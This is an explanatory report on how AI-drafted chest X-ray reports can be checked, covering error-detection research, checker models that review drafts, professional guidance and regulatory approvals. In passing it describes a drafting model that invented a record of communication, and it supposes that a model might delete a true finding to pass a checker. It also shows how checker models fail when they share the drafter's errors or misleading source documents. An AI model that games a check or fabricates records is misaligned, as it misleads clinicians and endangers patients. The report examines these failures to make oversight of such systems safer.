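The result on severity probably does carry over. Every planted error was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged that way. They also agreed less about which errors were significant (tau 0.40) than about how many errors there were (0.69). Software that warns only about "significant" errors will therefore seem too strict to some radiologists and too lax to others.

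Missing findings are hard to count even with the radiologist's report available. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) planted one, two or three errors of a single type in reports on many kinds of scan and asked language models to count them. The models' counts correlated more closely with the true number for false findings (tau of 0.87 to 0.91) than for missing findings (0.74 to 0.75). Whenever a report had more than one missing finding, the models counted too few.

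A score can also distort a model trained on it. According to RadMatch, using GREEN as a training reward favoured reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition.

### Proofreading the text

Software can check a draft for contradictions even without a radiologist's report to compare it with. Language models do this about as well as people. In a study described in RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), researchers planted 150 errors in a set of 200 X-ray, CT and MRI reports. GPT-4 found 124 of them (82.7%), according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*. Senior radiologists found 134 on average, and less senior radiologists and residents found 120.

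Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, trained a model specifically to find errors in chest X-ray reports. GPT-4 wrote 828 pairs of synthetic reports, one correct and one with errors, and altered 307 real reports from MIMIC-CXR. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B, an open model, on about 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its warnings that were right.

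| Error type | Example | Planted in the synthetic reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Findings: emphysema. Impression: no emphysema. | 299 | 0.769 |
| Left/right | Findings: right upper lobe. Impression: left upper lobe. | 233 | 0.772 |
| Interval change | Findings: lung volumes decreased. Impression: increased. | 62 | 0.750 |
| Transcription | "Chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion" | 489 | 0.828 |

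If the share of negation errors the model missed equaled the share of its negation warnings that were wrong, each was about 23%. Training raised the Llama model's overall F1 from 0.538 to 0.780, according to RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*. The negation score is the least certain of the four. When two reviewers checked a sample of the synthetic reports, they confirmed 95% of the planted left/right errors but only 63% of the negation errors, so some of the answers used to score the model were probably wrong.

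None of the four error types is an omission, and omissions can rarely be detected from the text alone. A draft that reads "Heart size normal. Lungs clear." is equally consistent whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax. A proofreader can notice when the findings mention a pneumothorax and the impression leaves it out, but not when both sections leave it out. A proofreader would also miss a false "No pneumothorax" that no other sentence contradicts.

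Proofreading is better suited to dictation than to AI drafts. Speech-recognition software can drop a "no" in one sentence and leave the correct version in another, which creates a contradiction that proofreading can catch, but a drafting model seldom contradicts itself.

### Proofreading real reports

Sun and colleagues also ran their model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports from patients with heart failure at a New York hospital. They flagged a report only if both models detected the same type of error, which left 606 reports, about 1 in 90. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one confirmed it in 163. Between 18% and 50% of the warnings were therefore false alarms, depending on whether one or both radiologists had to confirm the error. Nobody reviewed a sample of the other 54,733 reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

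Other researchers divide the work among several models. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of four programs, or agents, and ran it on 638 CT reports that radiologists at a Florida cancer centre had dictated. The first three agents sorted the sentences by organ. The fourth looked for contradictions, conflicts between the patient's sex and the organs described, and critical findings with no record that anyone had told the clinical team.

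The fourth agent flagged 90 reports (14.1%), 80 of them for a contradiction. It rated 44 of the flagged reports as minor, 40 as major and 6 (0.9% of all reports) as critical. The radiologists who reviewed a sample of 45 reports disagreed with each other about the severity of 15. They agreed that the agent was right about contradictions in 37 reports and had raised a false alarm in 5. One warning about a patient's sex arose because the agent mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's. The sample included only 4 reports that the system had not flagged, too few to show how often it misses an error.

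AI drafts would pose a particular problem for the check on communication, because software that looks only for a record of a call would probably accept an invented one, like the statement in MedVersa's draft for the 26-year-old man.

### Checking the text against the image

Software needs information from the X-ray to find a denial or omission that leaves no trace in the text. In *MedAutoCorrect*, an early attempt, Asiimwe, Surís and colleagues (2024) trained a model on more than 120,000 altered reports to mark each word as right or wrong given the image. They listed omission as a type of error but left it out of their experiments, and a method that marks words has no word to mark when a finding is missing.

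RAD-LINTER, which Cheng and colleagues described in November 2026, uses an existing classifier to give the X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for each of nine findings, including atelectasis, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. A score of 0.6 or more counts as high and a score of 0.2 or less as low. A small language model then compares the scores with the report and flags any disagreement.

| Report state | High score | Low score |
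|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | No flag | Flag: possible false affirmation |
| Uncertain | Flag: possible needless hedging | No flag |
| Denied | Flag: possible false denial | No flag |
| Not mentioned | Flag: possible omission | No flag |

The software never flags a finding whose score falls between the two cut-offs. Its rule for uncertain wording is crude, because a radiologist may have good reason to write "possible atelectasis" even if the classifier's score is high. The software also doesn't flag "possible pneumothorax" when the score is low, though that hedge may be just as unjustified.

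### The four-pair test

In an earlier version of their test, Cheng and colleagues planted errors in the text, and a model that received only the report did well. It could apparently recognise the altered reports without using the image scores at all. The researchers therefore left the reports unchanged and varied the scores. They took two real reports and two sets of scores from other patients, and combined them in all four ways:

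| | High atelectasis score | Low atelectasis score |
|---|---|---|
| Report A: "No atelectasis." | Disagreement | Agreement |
| Report B: "Atelectasis is present." | Agreement | Disagreement |

A program that uses only the report has to give the same answer to both pairs in a row, so it gets one right and one wrong. Likewise, a program that uses only the scores has to give the same answer to both pairs in a column. Each scores 50%, and only a program that compares the report with the scores can do better.

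On 131 such groups, RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for the keyword rules, which received the same reports and scores. RAD-LINTER got all four pairs right in 94.4% of the groups, compared with 56.5% for the keyword rules. The same language model without the special training judged 52.7% of the pairs correctly, barely better than guessing.

RAD-LINTER's advantage over the rules came from interpreting the wording. When the score was high and the report denied the finding or didn't mention it, the two methods were about equally accurate (97.4% for RAD-LINTER and 98.2% for the rules). When the report affirmed the finding, the rules were right on 77.1% of pairs with a low score and 69.5% of those with a high score. For hedged findings with a high score, they were right on 64.7%, though there were only 17 such pairs. RAD-LINTER did 18 to 33 percentage points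 better on these three kinds of pair. A department that mainly wants to catch missing findings may therefore gain little from the language model, since simple rules are about as good at noticing that a report doesn't affirm a finding.

The 98.5% measures agreement with the classifier, not with the truth. If the classifier wrongly gives a healthy lung a high score for effusion, the test counts it as correct to flag a report that rightly says there is no effusion. The researchers used automatic rules to decide what each report stated, and no clinician checked the answers. About three quarters of the groups concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis, and none concerned pneumothorax. The classifier's scores also came from different patients than the reports, so the test could not show how many real errors the software would find.

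### Resampling the draft

Another kind of check has the drafting model write several reports on the same X-ray. A finding that appears in only a few of them is more likely to be a guess. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure for two drafting models, MedVersa and RaDialog.

The software first generates the draft at a low "temperature", a setting that makes the model choose the most likely words almost every time. It then generates a set of other reports at a higher temperature, so that less likely words appear more often. GPT-4 counts how many of these reports support each sentence of the draft. For drafts from MedVersa, the software flags any sentence that fewer than six reports support. For example, if the draft reads "Small right pneumothorax" and only three of the other reports mention one, the software flags the sentence. The researchers chose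 the threshold using a separate set of 300 reports so that the software would wrongly flag no more than about 5% of correct sentences.

They then tested the method on 208 X-rays, counting a sentence as a hallucination if the radiologist's report did not fully support it. For MedVersa, the method flagged 28% of the hallucinated sentences, and 73% of its flags were right. For RaDialog, the figures were 24% and 71%. The method therefore missed about three in four hallucinations. Drafts with at least two flagged sentences contained 4.2 hallucinations on average, and the other drafts contained 1.9. The flags were most reliable for devices and bones. For the lungs, pleura and heart, about half of them were wrong.

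Resampling measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. The two models that denied every pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's experiment would probably repeat the denial each time they were resampled. Zhang and colleagues also count a denial as supported if the other reports don't mention the finding, so a false "No pneumothorax" is flagged only if enough of those reports say there is a pneumothorax.

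The method can't detect a missing finding because it checks only the sentences in the draft. Software could also look for findings that appear in several of the other reports but not in the draft, though this would flag more guesses.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a fairly accurate image classifier would raise many false alarms about a rare finding. The earlier example of 10,000 emergency patients included 200 with a pneumothorax, and MAIRA-2's drafts missed 89 of them. Suppose that a checker like RAD-LINTER compares each draft with a classifier that gives a high score to 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 5% of patients without one (invented figures). If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the draft's, it will flag 71 of the 89 missed cases:

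89 × 0.8 = 71

The drafts correctly reported no pneumothorax in 9,758 patients, and the classifier will wrongly flag 5% of these:

9,758 × 0.05 = 488

The radiologist would get 559 flags for a missed pneumothorax, and about one in eight would be correct. If the classifier had the same 5% false-alarm rate for each of nine findings and the errors were independent, 37% of patients with none of those findings would get at least one flag. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false alarms, but the software would also flag fewer of the missed cases.

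False alarms matter less when software can deal with them. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), six language models wrote notes from simulated patient records, and fixed rules and a second language model checked every entry before it was saved. Only 32% of the 595 blocked entries were wrong. However, the writing models could revise a blocked entry and try again, and they completed about as many tasks correctly as without the checks. If software sent back a chest X-ray draft because of a disputed pneumothorax, the drafting model would have no new image to consult. It might delete a true finding to pass the check, so a radiologist would have to settle the dispute.

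### Errors that the drafter and the checker share

The figure of 71 caught cases depends on the classifier's mistakes being unrelated to the draft's. They will often be related, because a sliver of air that is too faint for one model may be too faint for the other. A classifier with 80% sensitivity misses 40 of the 200 pneumothoraces. If all 40 are among the 89 that the drafts missed, the classifier will flag only 49 of those 89. If none of them are, it will flag all 89. Its sensitivity is 80% in both cases, so a department judging a classifier also needs to know how often it is right when the draft is wrong.

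Shared training data can also lead two models to make the same error. If a drafting model and a classifier both learned from reports that left out mildly enlarged hearts, both may treat such a heart as normal. A check that uses the drafting model's own image encoder would also miss whatever the encoder missed.

Misleading text can also affect both programs. Eminovic and colleagues put a plausible but wrong statement in some of the simulated records, such as a transfer letter that placed a pneumothorax on the wrong side. The writing models opened the misleading document in 83% of these tasks, and 58% of their serious false statements cited it as the source. The checks lowered the share of all tasks with a serious error from 19.4% to 13.2%, but 17.4% of tasks with a misleading document still had a serious error after the checks. The checker had access to the same documents as the writer, so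 a wrong statement with a source could look well supported to both.

The researchers tried a more capable checker with two of the models, and it did not reduce the number of serious errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 blocked about half as many entries as the smaller model it replaced, but a similar share of its blocks were unnecessary. These were text-only simulations of other documents, but a drafting model that receives the reason for the examination and an earlier report could pick up the same kind of mistake. If the earlier report wrongly put an effusion on the left, a checker that relied on that report would not flag a draft that repeated the error.

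Errors that both programs miss carry an added risk, because a radiologist may search less carefully when the software has raised no flag. In the example, if the two programs' mistakes were unrelated, 18 of the 200 pneumothoraces would be neither mentioned in the draft nor flagged. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the number would be 40.

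## What checks have radiology departments and professional societies proposed?

Radiology societies agree that a radiologist should check every AI draft, but they have given much less advice on how to check one. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology has issued the most specific position on chest X-ray drafts, and it supports using them only in health screening. American, British and European societies have mostly written guidance on imaging AI in general.

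### The Korean position

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Korean society's position, based on a survey of 20 thoracic radiologists. Each first tried a drafting tool on 60 chest X-rays from their own workplace, ten from each of six settings: health screening, hospital wards, the emergency department, intensive care, respiratory clinics and other outpatient clinics. They then rated 72 items on a nine-point scale in two rounds. An item reached consensus if at least 70% agreed.

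The radiologists reached consensus on 41 of the 72 items, but the consensus was often neutral, including on most questions about accuracy and everyday use. The society supports AI drafting only in health screening, with a radiologist validating the reports, and opposes stand-alone use in routine practice. It also wants the software improved, and society-endorsed training and guidelines in place, before hospitals adopt it. An earlier position paper from the same society, *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software as Medical Devices for Chest Radiography* by Hwang, Goo and Yoon, had likewise treated detection software as an aid to radiologists.

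In *AI-based report generation*, the sceptical blogger jryoungw reports that only two questions produced a favourable consensus, both about screening. One concerned the tool's reliability, and the other its use in hospitals where radiologists validate each report. The tool's accuracy was about 86% in screening and 60% to 69% in the other settings.

The 86% may be a poor measure of how well the tool finds disease. If 95 in 100 screening X-rays are normal, as Kim estimated, software that called every X-ray normal would be right 95% of the time. The radiologists chose their own cases, which may have included more disease than usual, but the tool may still have done better in screening mainly because more of the X-rays were normal. Omissions are also especially risky in screening, so the arrangement's safety depends heavily on the radiologist's check.

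The survey used KARA-CXR 1.0.0.3, the version that Hwang's team compared with radiologists' reports, according to AuntMinnie. The position dates from 2025, before Korea approved AIRead-CXR, so it is not a judgment on that product.

### American, British and European guidance

In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first practice parameter, or guidance document, for imaging AI. The text put to the council, the College's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers generative models, including vision-language models. It recommends that only physicians who could read the images without AI should use such tools, and advises against storing or sending out AI output until one of those physicians has worked it into the normal report. The College describes its parameters as educational and not as a legal standard of care.

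In a column on its website, the American College of Radiology says radiologists will have to learn to proofread AI drafts efficiently. It says that "in the best-case scenario" the task is like working with a senior resident.

British radiologists have a more explicit rule in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), under which reports should identify AI-generated content and a named human author should review, verify and approve all of it. The College also warns against using AI-generated formats to imply scrutiny that did not take place. A draft that lists "No rib fracture" when nobody has looked at the ribs would imply such scrutiny.

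The UK's Royal College of Radiologists excludes large language model tools from its guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). It is unclear whether the guidance applies to drafting models, which both interpret an image and write text. According to the college's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 11% of UK radiology departments already use AI to draft reports of some kind.

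*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), published for the European Society of Radiology, gives 12 recommendations on monitoring. A panel of 14 experts agreed on them, and they apply to AI devices in general. A speaker at the society's congress, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, called human review non-negotiable for reports written with a language model.

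### The 2025 debate on unsupervised reading

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), two Philadelphia radiologists debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. According to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them does not require a medical degree and AI can do it. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

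Jha's argument depends on whether another test follows the X-ray. The emergency patients in the Seoul study all had a CT scan the same day, which doctors could use to correct the X-ray report. But for Tracey, whose cancer was found late, and Fabian, whose feeding tube was in his lung, the X-ray reading determined what happened next.

RSNA also interviewed Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the reader studies of AIRead and KARA-CXR. She considers AI a good assistant but not ready to sign reports. When she compared four generative models, the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the hallucination rate from 5% to 55%. She said that autonomous reporting would require zero hallucination, consistent findings and a clear legal framework. By hallucination she means mentioning something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier X-ray it was never given. Eliminating hallucination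 would not be enough, since AIRead hardly ever hallucinated in this sense in the Seoul study but still missed two of the nine pneumothoraces.

### Eight checks and the errors they can catch

The table lists the main checks in the order a department would use them.

| Check | Errors it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the software locally | All four types, as rates | The error in a particular patient's draft |
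| Labelling AI text | None directly | All four types |
| Reading the image before the draft | All four types | Findings the radiologist would miss unaided |
| Confirming each line | False affirmations, false denials, hedging errors | Omissions |
| Comparing the draft with the signed report | Any error the radiologist corrected | Any error the radiologist signed |
| AI second reading after sign-off | False denials, omissions | False affirmations, hedging errors |
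| Discrepancy meetings | Any error somebody has noticed | Errors nobody noticed |
| Monitoring for drift | A change in any error rate the department measures | Errors that were there from the start |

### Testing the software locally

The American College of Radiology advises practices to agree on a pass mark and then test the software on their own images from a range of machines. They can do this on a separate system or with a few radiologists. The European Society of Radiology's *ESR Publishes AI Act Statement to Guide the EU AI Act Implementation* also calls for validation before and after clinical use. British guidance describes a "shadow mode", in which the software runs on real patients' images but clinicians do not see its results. A department could try this before it commits to buying.

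The best evidence for local testing is that models differ widely, as did Hong's four and the five in the Seoul study. A buyer who relied on results for one model could badly misjudge another. Researchers do not seem to have studied whether departments that test models locally sign fewer wrong reports.

A department's own signed reports are a weak reference standard for these tests, because the tests then miss any error that the model and the radiologist share. Using X-rays from patients who had a CT scan the same day avoids that problem, although those patients are usually sicker than average.

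### How many clean reports are enough?

Suppose a department checks n randomly chosen reports and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Reports checked, with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
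|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no serious errors in 300 reports therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. In a department that reads 50,000 chest X-rays a year, that could still mean almost 500 serious errors. In the Mayo Clinic study, senior radiologists confirmed critical errors in 1.2% of the original reports. A smaller audit of 100 reports with that error rate would find no critical errors about 30% of the time.

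The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit from 300 clean reports rises to about 2%. Missed errors are a realistic worry, since only one of three reviewers flagged most of the errors in the Mayo Clinic study.

A random sample is even less informative about a rare finding. At a rate of 2%, 300 emergency X-rays would include about six pneumothoraces. Even if the drafts stated all six, the model could still be missing up to 39% of pneumothoraces. To show that it misses fewer than 10%, a department would need correct drafts for 29 out of 29 patients with a pneumothorax, and finding that many would take about 1,450 X-rays. It would be quicker to collect old X-rays with known pneumothoraces, nodules and misplaced tubes, and to use a separate random sample to count false alarms.

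### Labelling AI text

A label lets a clinician or an investigator know that software wrote part of a report, though it does not correct the draft. The public seems to want this disclosure. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports that an independent British commission found broad support for AI in healthcare if people know when it is in use.

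Once a radiologist has edited an AI draft, it can be hard to say which words the label should cover. Labeling the whole report would be simple, but it would not show whether a false "No pneumothorax" came from the model or the radiologist. Keeping the original draft would show this. It is unknown whether a label makes anyone more likely to notice an error.

### Reading the image before the draft

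Neither the American parameter nor the British standards specify whether the radiologist should look at the image or the draft first. Reading the image first should reduce automation bias. In the earlier example of 200 pneumothoraces, it could at best cut the number missed from about 51 to 20.

Radiologists may abandon an opinion they have not written down once they read the AI draft. Two radiologists in Hong's study dropped a nodule that they had reported in an earlier session without AI. A stricter version of the check would hide the draft until the radiologist had recorded the main findings, which would also give the department a record of what the radiologist saw unaided.

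Any such rule would add time to reporting. X-ray reporting was about 31% more efficient with AI drafts, according to Nina Kottler's research on eight million CT and X-ray reports, described in Hall (2026) in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*. A department that bought the software to save time may be reluctant to give up part of that gain.

### Confirming each line

The British standards call for careful proofreading to prevent missing negatives, wrong words and findings on the wrong side. The College also encourages hospitals to hold a report for up to two minutes after signing, so that its author can correct typing errors. Proofreading the text alone will not reveal a well-written sentence that wrongly says a finding is absent, so the radiologist has to check each sentence against the image.

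Software can require the radiologist to confirm AI-drafted text piece by piece. The tool in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* suggests text in light grey as the radiologist types. The radiologist presses a key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. The tool shows only suggestions that the model gives a probability above 0.5. But stock phrases such as "No pneumothorax" are among the most likely wordings, so the threshold will probably filter out unusual wording better than it filters out false statements that a finding is absent.

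Confirming every line can also cancel out the time saved. Northwestern's radiologists saved about 29 seconds per X-ray with drafts. If a draft had ten sentences and each took an extra three seconds to confirm, that saving would be gone. Hong told RSNA that revising a draft can be at least as burdensome as writing a report from scratch. She cited a study in which thoracic radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI reports without changes.

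This check cannot catch omissions, so a department would have to add a list of findings to look for on every X-ray, whether or not the draft mentions them.

### Comparing the draft with the signed report

The American College of Radiology advises practices to log, in a standard format, each time a radiologist accepts, rejects or overrides AI output. Its Assess-AI registry automates part of this work. A language model extracts findings from the signed reports, and the registry compares them with the AI's output and with results from other hospitals. The registry covers findings including pneumothorax, pleural effusion, misplaced tubes and free air in the abdomen. In a column on its website, the College said it was still working on extending the registry to drafting models.

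An American ultrasound standard already requires the final report to document any significant discrepancy with the preliminary one, according to Elnaeem (2026) in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

The comparison shows which errors radiologists corrected, and patterns in those corrections can reveal a model's weaknesses, but it misses any errors left in the signed reports. In the example of 200 pneumothoraces, MAIRA-2's drafts missed 89. Radiologists who searched carefully would correct 69 of these, while those influenced by the drafts would correct only 38. The log would then show far fewer disagreements, and the model would seem to have improved when the radiologists had become less careful. Only a separate check of the images can confirm that a falling disagreement rate reflects a better model.

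### AI second reading after sign-off

A second program can look for errors in reports that the radiologist has already signed. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested this at a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. Software from the company Oxipit read 25,104 X-rays and compared its findings with the signed reports. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed every disagreement and sent the relevant ones back to the hospitals.

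| Stage | X-rays | Share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports checked | 25,104 | 100% |
| Flagged by the software | 5,289 | 21.1% |
| Judged a relevant miss by the company's radiologist | 47 | 0.2% |
| Confirmed by the hospital's radiologist | 35 | 0.1% |

The 35 confirmed misses were 25 lung nodules, 6 small pneumothoraces and 4 areas of consolidation. The software raised about 151 flags for each confirmed miss. The company's radiologist dismissed most flags almost at once, spending about three seconds on average and less than five hours in total. That is roughly eight minutes per confirmed miss, which seems reasonable for finding a nodule that might be cancer. But a department without such a service would have to find a radiologist willing to reject more than 99% of the flags.

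The 0.1% is a minimum because three seconds is a short time to judge a faint nodule, the reviewer had no earlier X-rays, and nobody reviewed the 19,815 unflagged X-rays. Topff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software found relevant misses in 2.4% of 4,208 X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, with false alarms in 14.0%.

The software looked for seven types of abnormality that the report might have missed, so it could not detect an abnormality reported in error or a hedging error. It excluded bedside X-rays, on which misplaced tubes are especially important. The reports dated from 2018 and 2021–22, so AI presumably drafted none of them. If AI drafts led radiologists to miss more abnormalities, a second reading by software would find more, provided that the drafting and checking programs did not share weaknesses. Even then, a clinician might have acted on the report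 before the correction arrived.

### Discrepancy meetings

Many British departments hold meetings at which radiologists discuss errors and learn from them. The Royal College of Radiologists wants these meetings to cover AI errors, and the American College of Radiology recommends something similar through peer-learning programmes. If three AI drafts in a month omitted a nodule behind the heart, for example, a meeting could reveal the pattern and the department could tell everyone to check there.

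However, the meetings depend on the other checks to supply cases. Radiologists rarely correct a report after signing it, so a meeting that relied on such corrections would cover very few errors. Experts also often disagree about whether a case is a discrepancy. The meetings are better suited to finding patterns than to estimating an error rate.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a decline in a model's performance over time, often because the patients, the X-ray machines or the software have changed. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where AI flagged three times as many mammograms after an upgrade to the imaging software, nearly half of all examinations. Recalibrating the AI solved the problem. A drafting model could change just as suddenly, but the change would be harder to notice if the model began to leave out findings instead of flagging more.

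Cuocolo and colleagues recommend that suppliers review performance every 6 to 12 months and publish baseline accuracy with a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval. They also want hospitals to collect the data centrally rather than rely on individual doctors to volunteer reports. The American parameter adds that practices should decide in advance who has the authority to switch the software off.

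An audit needs enough cases to show whether a change is real or due to chance. The British guidance gives an example in which disagreements between AI and radiologists about pneumothorax rise from 3% to 8%, prompting a review. That rise could easily be due to chance if each audit covered 100 cases, but almost certainly not if each covered 400.

A department could also rerun the software on the same set of X-rays with known findings after every update. The results would not depend on how carefully radiologists had edited the drafts that month, and they could show whether the model had started to miss pneumothoraces. The test would not reveal problems caused by new patients or new machines, so the department would still need to audit recent reports.

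## What do regulators require of AI-drafted reports?

Regulators treat software that drafts chest X-ray reports as a medical device, so companies need permission to sell it. South Korea has approved two products. The United States has approved none, although some American radiology practices already use drafts in research studies. British rules require a person to sign every report. In the European Union, one company has certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a human check.

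### South Korea's two approvals

South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025. The same day, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. The guideline gives examples of such devices and explains how to complete and submit an application (MLex, *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices*, 2025). The ministry's slides on the Act (MFDS, 2025) describe plans to accept more kinds of health data as evidence, including data from routine care, and to have companies plan later product changes in advance. Such planning matters for drafting software because retraining a model may reduce invented findings but increase missed ones.

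In September 2026, the ministry's evaluation institute added a guideline on approving digital device software for professional use. *식약처, '전문가용 디지털의료기소프트웨어' 허가·심사 기준 마련* (신, 2026) reports that the guideline aims to make decisions more consistent and transparent. Both drafting products already had approval by then.

In April 2025, Soombit.ai received South Korea's first permission for a clinical trial of generative software that drafts X-ray readings (Yoo, 2025, *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*). Its software, AIRead-CXR, was approved a year later. Public details of the trial's design and endpoint are hard to find. The Seoul study, in which AIRead's drafts had fewer serious errors than radiologists' reports, can't substitute for them because it tested an earlier research version.

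In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved a trial of Deepnoid's M4CXR at Kangbuk Samsung Hospital and Boramae Medical Center, as Asia Business Daily's *Deepnoid Receives MFDS Approval for Clinical Trial Plan of Generative AI 'M4CXR'* reported. The trial used existing X-rays to compare the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports. The drafts were "non-inferior", according to Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*. In June 2026, the ministry approved the software for 41 types of finding as a Class 3 device, the second-highest of four risk classes.

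"Non-inferior" means the drafts were not worse by more than a margin set in advance. As an invented example, suppose the margin is five percentage points, and 100 of 1,000 radiologists' reports and 120 of 1,000 drafts contain an incorrect diagnosis. If the two sets are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points. The upper end is below five points, so the drafts count as non-inferior.

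The same result could hide a large change in the kind of error:

| Incorrect diagnoses per 1,000 reports (invented) | Radiologists | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| False affirmations | 50 | 20 |
| False denials | 10 | 30 |
| Omissions | 40 | 70 |
| **Total** | **100** | **120** |

Here the drafts miss twice as many findings as the radiologists and still pass. Kim's account of the real trial gives no margin, no error rates and no separate figures for omissions, denials or hedging errors. It also leaves unclear whether "possible pneumothorax" counted as an incorrect diagnosis in a patient without one.

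The drafts were non-inferior to radiologists' own reports at both hospitals, in every age group, and in outpatient clinics, emergency departments, health screening and inpatient wards. That is a wider range than the Korean thoracic radiologists' society supports, though its members had tried a different product. The trial does not show how accurate a report is after a radiologist has edited the draft, which is how hospitals are meant to use the software.

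By the end of August 2026, Deepnoid had agreed to supply M4CXR to Pusan National University Hospital and Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital, the second through a health ministry programme for regional hospitals, according to Money Today's *DeepNoid supplies chest X-ray AI 'M4CXR' to Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital* (2026). Deepnoid had planned to enter the market outside national health insurance, under a scheme that defers the usual evaluation of new medical technology. Hospitals may therefore use the software for some time before anyone formally assesses what it adds to care.

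### What an American breakthrough designation means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives breakthrough designation to devices that could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or debilitating condition more effectively, according to MedTech Dive. The company that makes the device gets regular contact with the agency, priority in the review queue and, where appropriate, a more flexible trial design. The FDA has designated nearly 1,300 products and does not usually tell the company or the public why a device qualified (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

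Breakthrough designation does not mean the FDA has found that the device works. According to Harrison.ai's own press release, 16% of breakthrough devices have reached the market with FDA authorisation, which would be about 200 of the 1,300.

Three companies have announced designations for software that drafts chest X-ray reports:

| Product | Announced | What the company has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
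| Cognita CXR | March 2026 | Interpretation 18% more efficient; detection of certain findings improved by 16% to 65% |
| Aidoc First Read | June 2026 | Designation covers four life-threatening findings; the software is to cover more than 100 |
| Harrison.ai | November 2026 | Reporting time cut by 49%; drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed |

The FDA breakthrough device designation for Cognita's chest X-ray model was reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Cognita's figures come from its internal validation, described in AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*.

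Aidoc's First Read is meant to write about more than 100 findings, but the FDA considered only four of them for the product's breakthrough designation, as Aidoc (2026) notes in small print. Aidoc declined to give MedTech Dive the full list. A hospital that reads "breakthrough" in a headline could easily assume that the designation applies to the whole draft.

Harrison.ai's 63% is an average over 14 findings that the American College of Radiology classes as actionable, and it counts only abnormalities that the radiologist had already missed. If a radiologist misses 10 of 100 abnormalities, the drafts would include about six of those ten. The figure doesn't measure how many of the other 90 the drafts leave out, or how many findings they invent. A radiologist who relied on the drafts could miss more than six of those 90, and so miss more abnormalities overall than without the drafts.

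### A cleared detector and unapproved drafts

In September 2026 DeepHealth announced that the FDA had cleared a different kind of tool, its Chest XRay software, which marks suspicious areas on the image. It covers four categories: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in and around the space between the lungs, and abnormalities of the pleural space, such as pneumothorax. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

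DeepHealth's tool marks the image, and the radiologist writes the findings. The tool can mark a healthy area or miss a diseased one, but it cannot write "No pneumothorax" or choose between "possible" and "likely". A radiologist may still take an unmarked lung to be clear, so some risk of a false denial remains.

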